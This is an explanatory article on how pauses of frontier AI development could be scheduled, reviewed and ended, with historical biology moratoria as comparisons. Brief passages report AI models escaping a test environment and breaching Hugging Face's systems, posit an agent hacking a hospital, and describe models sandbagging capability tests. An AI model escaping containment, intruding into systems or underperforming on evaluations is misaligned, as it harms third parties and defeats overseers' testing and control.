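# Fixed review intervals and scheduled pauses in frontier AI development

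## What is a scheduled pause with fixed review points?

A scheduled pause is a halt to a defined part of artificial intelligence (AI) development, with a known date on which it either ends or is first reviewed. If the halt continues, further reviews follow at planned intervals. A ban, by contrast, has no planned end, and an open-ended moratorium lasts until someone decides to lift it. The proposals concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, such as the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

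Many people who want slower development avoid the word "pause" and speak of "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He would let training continue but wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The distinction matters less when designing a schedule, because pacing needs review dates as much as a pause does, and a review can turn one into the other.

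### What a pause can cover

A training run is the computation that produces a model or improves it. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Later stages turn it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company can estimate that number before the run begins, which makes it convenient for setting a legal threshold above which a rule applies. The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is a set of technical and legal controls for blocking runs above an agreed threshold.

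"Compute" also has a wider sense. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, uses it to mean the chips, data centers and electricity that a company uses. The company can divide these among serving customers (which engineers call inference), research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A pause can therefore stop capability research while customers keep using existing models and safety research continues. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a company would leave a one-year pause with four times the hardware it had at the start. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so the company's capability research would restart at twice its old speed.

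Drafters have to choose which activities to stop, and each choice allows others to continue. If only pretraining stops, a company can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. Stopping all training prevents this but still lets engineers develop better algorithms and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that capability comes from computing power and algorithms together, so progress can continue through one if only the other is limited. It estimates that the size of chip cluster inspectors would need to monitor shrinks threefold each year. A fixed threshold therefore becomes looser over time, which is one of the clearest reasons to schedule reviews.

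The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes the broadest version in *How to pace the US frontier*. This pause would stop every improvement in frontier capability, including in models that companies keep for internal use. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Even then, the group concedes, companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. A looser version of the rule would slow capability progress instead of stopping it. For example, companies could be required to use 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for capability work.

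Other proposals restrict what companies do with a finished model, without restricting its training. They target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A waiting period sets a minimum time between the end of a model's training and its use in building more capable models. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, while Amodei's November 2026 proposal has a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

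A pause on public release is the easiest kind for outsiders to observe, and it protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does little about danger inside the laboratory. In the incident that most alarmed the industry in 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pause on release would not have applied to it.

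A company can also pause several activities at once on different terms, so a statement that it "has paused" can refer to any of them. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks and then released it to a limited set of users, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

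### Three ways a pause can end

The simplest kind of pause ends on a set date. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, for example, asked for a pause of at least six months. Anyone can tell whether a date has passed, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this the main advantage of a fixed time limit that ends with a conference and a vote on extension. Governments are familiar with such limits from other agreements and can use one temporarily while they work out something better. But the passing of a date doesn't show whether the danger has changed. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can use the pause to prepare a burst of development, and everyone with a stake in the outcome knows when to lobby.

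A pause can instead end when a condition is met, such as a licensing law taking effect or a safety method passing a test. Some company policies already take this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they would put development on hold until their controls suffice, and credits Meta with a four-step process for doing so. Unlike a date, a condition ties the restart to the reason for the pause. But conditions are hard to word because, as Finke points out, accuracy conflicts with verifiability. "Researchers know how to control such systems" would be the right condition if people could agree on when it was met. It is easy to check whether "the legislature has passed a licensing law", but the law may be useless. Companies with money at stake will also try to satisfy the text of a condition regardless of its purpose, and if nobody can meet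 the condition, the pause becomes a ban.

The remaining method is to let a named body decide. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly and must approve any relaxation. Such a council can respond to evidence the drafters did not foresee. But it may weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. For example, one may worry more about mass unemployment and the other about rogue AI systems. Governments that expect such a disagreement may refuse to join.

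Real designs mix these. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period and founding an organization at its outset. When the period ends, the organization would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

Sunset clauses and review clauses can look similar, but they have opposite effects when nobody acts. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the responsible body renews it. A review clause requires somebody to examine the rule by a set date but does not end it. For example, one statute might read "This halt ends on June 1, 2028, unless Congress extends it", and another "The Secretary shall report on this halt by June 1, 2028". If Congress deadlocks that spring, companies may start training on June 2 under the first statute but not under the second, however favorable the Secretary's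 report.

Under a sunset clause, supporters of the pause must win a vote to extend it, while under a review clause, opponents must win a vote to end it. Finke's time limit with a vote on extension is a sunset clause, whereas a limit that stays until an expert council approves relaxing it works more like a review clause. A single law can contain both, for example a review every six months and a sunset after two years.

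### The five parts of a review schedule

A full schedule sets out the interval, the reviewer, the evidence, the default rule and the route to an emergency review, so neither clause is a schedule by itself.

The review interval is the time between two planned reviews. The reviewer is the person or body that makes the decision at each review, and someone else may collect the facts. Amodei, for example, wants third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, but somebody else could decide whether to extend or lift a limit.

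The schedule should also specify what evidence is due, who must provide it and when, because reviewers without new evidence can only repeat the last decision. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capabilities on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and to adjust its limits in response. Some of the tests behind the score would stay private so that companies could not tailor their models to them. The group still expects attempts to cheat. For example, a company might train a model to do badly on tests of AI research skill. Auditors could try to detect this by training the model further on such tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

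The default rule determines whether the pause lapses or continues if the review date passes without a decision. An emergency review is an unscheduled review triggered by an event. The rules have to specify who can call one and what it can decide, because otherwise the reviewer must wait for the next scheduled date even if the facts change.

In a hypothetical example, a country halts all training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP on March 1, 2027, but leaves existing models in use. A board of six scientists and officials reviews the halt every six months, starting on September 1, and decides by majority vote. Thirty days before each review, companies must hand over their compute records and the results of agreed safety tests. If the board reaches no decision, the halt continues for three months and then lapses. Between scheduled reviews, the national AI safety institute can call an emergency review within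 ten days of a serious incident. An emergency review can tighten the halt but not lift it.

In May an AI agent at one company breaks into a hospital's servers. The institute calls an emergency review, and the board lowers the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. On September 1 the board splits three to three, so the default rule extends the halt to December 1. If the board is still split then, training resumes without anyone having judged it safe. The members know this, so the three who favor the pause have a reason to accept a higher threshold in November.

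### Why the question is live

Two appeals in 2026 made such details a practical matter. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development but, as Nolan reported, did not yet ask any company to slow down. Amodei called on companies to slow down on September 12, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face breach could be capable of taking over the internet. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), and Microsoft's Satya Nadella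 followed a day later. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed both a moratorium and an "emergency session" of Congress to regulate AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, likened the plan to a cartel.

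Critics worry mainly that China would catch up, and Amodei partly shares that worry. He accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects without such limits will pull ahead. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. On those figures, a pause that only democracies observe has to be short, and a first review after a year would come too late. A pause that included China could last longer, but The Indian Express reported that Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits instead.

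Even some signatories of the July letter doubt whether deliberate pacing can work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. Sawyer signed anyway, reasoning that a planned approach is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

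## Does a pause with an end date make AI safer?

Most arguments about dated pauses go back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

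The letter also called for labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, decide who is liable for harm and fund safety research.

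That is a lot to do in six months, and the letter left out most of what a review schedule needs. It didn't specify who would decide whether training could resume or what test would have to be met first. "At least" six months implies that the pause might be extended, but nobody was assigned to make that decision. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that the pause would build the political will to finish. The letter's sponsors therefore expected the work to be incomplete when the minimum period ended, and they had no stated plan for what would happen then.

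### What happened in the six months

The labs did not pause. When the period ended in September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead". Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun and listed companies' moves since then, including Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

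Governments discussed regulating AI more than they legislated. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and polls showing public alarm. In the same statement, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said that no new laws had passed. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, but the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that these were "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter's authors had lost the trust of the developers they needed to persuade by publishing it.

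Six months is a short time to judge a political campaign, and by the pause letter's first anniversary, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre (2024) welcomed all three in *The Pause Letter* but wrote that AI companies had, if anything, sped up.

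The episode is good evidence that competing labs will not stop in response to a letter alone. Because no pause took place, it provides no evidence of how a pause would have affected safety, and answers to that question rest on argument and estimates.

### Nobody would defend the six-month version

In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Every participant thought that AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for simply asking labs to stop for six months. Many participants had nevertheless signed the letter calling for such a pause. Alexander thinks the letter was a compromise that people signed to support whichever stronger position they actually held.

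Those positions ranged from Rob Bensinger's defense of a total stop to Nora Belrose's opposition to any pause. An anonymous researcher at a major lab argued for conditional pauses, which Alexander groups with the "surgical" pause, a halt that would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted regulation, and a pause could last until a regulator was in place to examine frontier models. Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, as some earlier moratoria had. Manheim thought afterward that nearly all of this disagreement was about predictions, such as how hard AI will be to control, rather than values.

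Alexander gives three reasons why no one defended the simple six-month pause. Progress would build up during the pause and arrive all at once afterward, careful developers would lose ground to everyone else, and six months was too short to delay anything. All three reasons are partly empirical, and the evidence on each is better now than it was in 2023.

### How much progress piles up?

During a pause on training, chipmakers keep improving chips, companies keep buying them, and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods. These gains build up into what is called a compute overhang, which a company can use all at once when the pause ends. The worry is that the next model will then be much stronger than the last. Developers learn from each model how to handle a slightly stronger one, and a large jump skips those lessons. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, attributes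 almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such sudden jumps. On that view, a pause could add more risk than its safety research removes.

Belrose measures the overhang by how much computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips, the main hardware for training. Between 2006 and 2021, that amount doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, but only about 15 percent more after six months (2 to the power of 0.2). Belrose's figures are therefore a strong argument against lifting a very long pause all at once, but a weak one against a six-month pause.

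The overhang grows much faster if companies keep adding chips. Suppose, as Gan does, that installed compute doubles every six months whatever happens. A company starts with 100 units of compute and begins a training run every three months, using all its compute for each. After the first run, the government halts training for a year. It then either removes all limits on the size of a run or doubles the permitted size every three months.

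| Month | Run size without a pause | Pause, limit removed at once | Pause, limit raised in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 141 | none | none |
| 6 | 200 | none | none |
| 9 | 283 | none | none |
| 12 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 15 | 566 | 566 | 400 |
| 18 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Without a pause, each run is about 1.4 times the size of the one before. If the government removes the limit at once, the first run after the pause is four times the size of the last run before it, and nobody has studied the three models that would have come between. On the same assumptions, a six-month pause skips one model, and the first run after it is twice the size of the last run before it.

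Raising the limit in steps, the usual reply to the overhang argument, cuts the largest jump from fourfold to twofold. Belrose accepts that this helps but not that it solves the problem, because the amount of hardware that companies may legally use still grows faster than it would have without a pause. In the table, permitted compute doubles every three months after the pause, compared with every six months without one. A government could avoid the faster growth by raising the limit only 1.4-fold each quarter, starting at 141 units in month 12. The company would then always be nine months behind its original path and have nearly three times as much compute as it could use in any one run. This would be a permanent speed limit rather than a pause with an end date, and the idle chips would give the company a lasting incentive to cheat or lobby.

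Capability grows much more slowly than compute, so a fourfold jump in compute is less dramatic than it sounds. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If all the progress delayed by a six-month pause arrived in one day, the best score would rise by about seven points. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, released three months apart in late 2024, differ by six points. The jump after a six-month pause would thus be similar to one users have already experienced, though the jump after a ten-year pause would have no precedent. Even the six-month jump would be larger if progress has sped up since then, and a few points may matter a great deal when they separate a model that cannot break into secure systems from one that can.

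### Is six months long enough to stop anything?

In 2023 most people in the debate believed that a company needed more than six months to prepare between big training runs. If they were right, a company could observe an entire six-month pause, keep preparing, and start training its next model on the original date.

This objection is weaker now, because training no longer consists mainly of one large run every year or two. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. American firms devote more than half of their computing resources to it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Releases have also become frequent. The Chinese company Moonshot released major versions of its Kimi model in July 2025, January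 2026 and July 2026. A six-month halt to all training would set such a company back by about one release, though a halt to pretraining alone could still have almost no effect.

### Who gains when a careful developer stops?

The companies most likely to observe a voluntary pause are those that care most about safety, so a pause without enforcement shifts the lead toward those that care less. In a podcast essay, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a lab that pauses alone will soon fall further behind than it would now. Today a lab that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months' progress in that time. Rodriguez concludes that the rules have to bind all companies at once and suggests, as one option, a slowly rising ceiling on training compute. This answer is convincing within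 one country, where a law can stop every competitor on the same day.

An end date does not stop Chinese labs from closing the gap during a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", a claim that had more margin then than it does now. Epoch AI, like Finke, puts the average American lead at seven months, but the lead has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. If Chinese labs kept their pace through a six-month American halt, an average lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. The surgical pause has the same difficulty. Alexander illustrates it with a pause of 1.9999 years when a rival is two years behind. That works in principle, but nobody can measure a lead that varies between four and 14 months precisely enough to pause for nearly all of it.

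### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

All of this arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes this. It estimates that Chinese labs are 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow the United States. The analyst calls this effect "drafting", after the way a cyclist riding behind the leader meets less wind and keeps up with less effort.

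The first number comes largely from Epoch AI's comparison of public releases. The analyst thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The second number is based on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which started with computing power. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months. IFP then estimated how much of this Chinese labs recover through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and arrived at 6.5 months.

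Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI observes. This match is encouraging, but it cannot show that distillation is the cause, because anything else that helps Chinese labs would close the same gap. The ChinaTalk analyst suspects that following the leaders saves somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy training datasets cheaply a few months late, copy published techniques and sometimes steal secrets.

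The analysis applies these estimates to two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what companies put into research, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate the work. The United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ground. In the second, which the analyst does not count as pacing, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If US labs wait an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap stays roughly the same or even widens.

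A complete halt of fixed length would probably hurt the American lead more than either of these. Chinese labs could keep learning from American models already on sale while the American frontier stood still, but they would find it hard to get past that frontier this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up: finding better algorithms and data, copying others' innovations, and training on rivals' models. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking. A short halt would therefore be more likely to shrink the lead than to reverse it.

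Much depends on how important distillation is to Chinese labs, and the evidence conflicts. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output, and it can improve a weak model a lot. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from the lab's own strongest model. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese labs' lag could almost double without distillation. However, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on American output gives Chinese labs a useful start but is far from the main source of their progress, so losing access to it would not slow them much.

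American companies have since begun something close to an experiment by making it harder to harvest data from their models. Anthropic reports that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of such safeguards. This supports the ChinaTalk view, but the article's sources are anonymous. The United States also restricted Chinese access to rented chips that month, so the two effects will be hard to separate from now on.

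If the safeguards keep Chinese labs from copying American models, a US pause would also do less to slow those labs. The United States would have a longer lead, but China would close it faster during a pause. The safeguards work least well for coding, according to ChinaTalk, because a model's actions on a programmer's computer stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

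Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks total compute matters more than months of lead, because the lasting American advantage is having nine times as much of it. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that rate, an American lab that came out of a pause level with its Chinese rival would regain a six-month lead in about seven months, provided the rival could not copy its work. The argument depends on chip controls continuing to work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign data centers supply a fifth of China's AI compute, and doubts whether the US Commerce Department will enforce its new rule against them.

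Better estimates may not produce political agreement on how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington that question and getting no clear answer. If they would always want a larger lead, a pause that has to wait for a safe lead will never begin.

### Using the time, or taking longer

Even a harmless pause is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Alexander accepts that six months would help researchers learn to control AI, but thinks a simple pause wastes much of the benefit because researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Belrose goes further and blames the poor record of safety research before 2020 on the lack of anything like a general AI system to study. This was a serious objection to pausing at GPT-4, but it has less force now that researchers have far more capable models, including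 some that misbehave in ways nobody fully understands. Those models would give them enough to study for six months.

The choice of task matters more. The 2023 letter called for work that its authors knew could not be finished in the time. Securing the labs would be a better task, and Parrack makes it central to the case for pacing because a rival that steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can wipe out a lead overnight. Frontier labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a hostile state, but a reviewer could set specific security measures at the start of a pause and check them at the end. Full protection would take longer than one short pause, which is a reason to divide the work into stages rather than put it off.

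Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control an AI much more capable than people, so a pause for that purpose should not end on a fixed date. The Future of Life Institute itself has replaced a date with conditions. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The prohibition could not expire before its conditions were met, but the statement, like the 2023 letter, does not name anyone to decide when that has happened.

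A long pause also becomes harder to maintain each year, because inspectors must watch smaller and smaller computers, eventually including ordinary ones. Barnett expects that such a pause would either require increasingly harsh international pressure or collapse and release the entire overhang at once. Alexander adds a risk that advocates seldom consider, which is that civilization may fail without AI. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent, mainly because of engineered pandemics and political decay. He therefore favors short, carefully timed pauses over both an indefinite stop and no pause at all. His estimates are guesses, and a reader who puts the risk from AI much higher will reach a different conclusion.

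## How have earlier pauses in research and industry ended?

Barnett fears that a temporary AI pause would become permanent. Five earlier pauses are documented well enough to partly test that fear. Three, all in biology, ended in new rules. A fourth, also in biology, has run far past its schedule, and the fifth, the halt to commercial whaling, has continued for 36 years past its review date. None ended early. People at least began to observe all five, so these cases show how pauses end but not how often people ignore calls for one, as the AI labs did in 2023.

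### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. They mostly used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread new genes among people and animals. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem. On July 26, 1974, a committee of the academy published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) in *Science*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee advised only caution for experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

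The committee set no end date. It wanted the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. But it asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it asked for an international meeting early the next year. These requests largely made up for the lack of an end date by giving the deferral a reviewer, a document to produce and an approximate review date.

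Scientists and officials kept to this plan. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists, but calls the moratorium "universally observed". NIH set up its committee in October 1974, and an international group of 150 scientists met with lawyers and others at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference closed. The conference statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in June 1975, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

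The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months if it ended when scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced it with graded precautions, or 23 months if it ended when NIH turned those precautions into rules. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) uses the later date. NIH loosened the rules over the following years as the feared harms did not appear, but it never dropped them. It first proposed replacing them entirely in its *Request for Comment* (August 2026).

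The recombinant DNA pause most resembles the frontier AI case in who asked for it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had made some of the first recombinant molecules, signed a letter that restricted their own field, much as AI company employees did in July 2026. Berg and colleagues also admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk. The commercial position was very different, because hardly anyone in 1974 had a financial stake in recombinant DNA. By the time that changed, the rules were nearly finished. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued the rules.

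### Bird flu, 2012–2013

The next three pauses concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. On January 20, 2012, they and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on any experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets (*Nature* news release, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012).

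The 60-day pause in H5N1 research would have ended on March 20. The researchers wanted the time for international discussion of how the work could safely continue, but they named nobody to decide that. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported on the day of the announcement that the World Health Organization was still trying to organize a forum. Experts at the forum, held in Geneva in mid-February, recommended a longer pause. The researchers agreed and this time set no end date, so that governments could review safety and security conditions in the laboratories.

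About eight months into the moratorium on avian flu transmission research, some of the researchers observing it argued that scientists whose governments had approved the work should be allowed to resume. In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* because some countries had met its aims and others nearly had. They asked laboratories to keep waiting in countries that had not yet set their conditions for the work, including the United States, which published its funding rules the following month.

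The 2012 pause in research on H5N1 bird flu transmission was announced for 60 days but lasted a year. Sixty days was enough time to hold a meeting but too short for any government to write rules, so there was nothing to decide on when the 60 days ended. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter on AI was also too short for governments to write rules.

The bird flu pause is a better model of how AI companies might stop than of how they might restart. A few dozen scientists who knew one another, most of them dependent on public money, called, extended and ended it. They could restart country by country because a laboratory that waited a few more months lost little except priority in publishing, whereas an AI company that waited while its foreign rivals trained could lose its lead.

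### The US funding pause, 2014–2017

The bird flu researchers had chosen to stop. On October 17, 2014, the White House went further and stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists already doing such work, whoever funded it, to stop voluntarily. Again the pause had no end date and would last until a public review produced a new federal policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, would draft the recommendations.

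The board reported in May 2016, after 19 months, and the government took another 19 months to act. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause on December 19 of that year, when its parent department adopted a review procedure. Under this procedure, a departmental panel examined experiments likely to create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens before NIH could fund them, though few projects reached the panel.

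The pause's scope was unclear from the start because it applied to experiments that officials reasonably expected to make a virus more dangerous, so someone had to predict each experiment's result. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a disputed case from 2016. The EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, proposed inserting fragments of bat coronaviruses into copies of the MERS virus and testing whether the results could infect animal and human cells. NIH grant managers flagged the plan, but they and an internal committee decided that the pause did not cover it. An AI pause that applied to "dangerous capabilities" would require the same kind of prediction before each training run. A compute threshold would avoid this problem, but it would cover some harmless runs and miss some dangerous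 ones.

The government could easily enforce this pause by withholding grants, because the researchers had few other sources of money. No government has the same control over the funding of frontier AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

Among the biological cases, President Trump's order of May 5, 2025 comes closest to a modern pause with deadlines. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined such research much more broadly than the 2014 pause had, to include work on any infectious agent or toxin. The suspension would last "at least until the completion" of a new oversight policy, which the White House science office had 120 days to write.

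The order came one day before a 2024 Biden administration policy was due to take effect, and it replaced that policy with a promise to write better rules. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

| Task in the order | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
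| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | August 3, 2025 | Issued November 5, 2026; in full force from October 2027 |
| New policy on dangerous research | September 2, 2025 | Approved July 20, 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | November 1, 2025 | Passed to a working group in July 2026 |

The science office missed the deadline for the main policy by ten and a half months. When the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) asked about the delay that September, the office did not reply. One critic the magazine interviewed saw no practical reason for the delay. The DNA rules came 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) could report only that a working group would explore further action on privately funded research.

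Officials also changed the conditions for ending the suspension. Under the order, it would last until the policy was completed. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued six weeks later, said it would last until the policy was implemented and ruled out exceptions, although the order had allowed for them. The policy itself, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up a new independent review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that NIH will lift the suspension only then.

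The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to create the review body. It set the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reported in August that the flagged projects were still on hold, 15 months after an order that had allowed four months for the policy. If every agency used all the time it had, the suspension would end between mid-November and mid-January.

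The policy permanently bars federal funding for some of the suspended research, namely work that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers may still propose work that might meet the definition, but the review body must examine it first, normally within 90 days. The White House science office must review the whole policy at least every four years. For part of the field, then, a temporary suspension became a ban, as Barnett feared, though officials chose that result openly and published their reasons.

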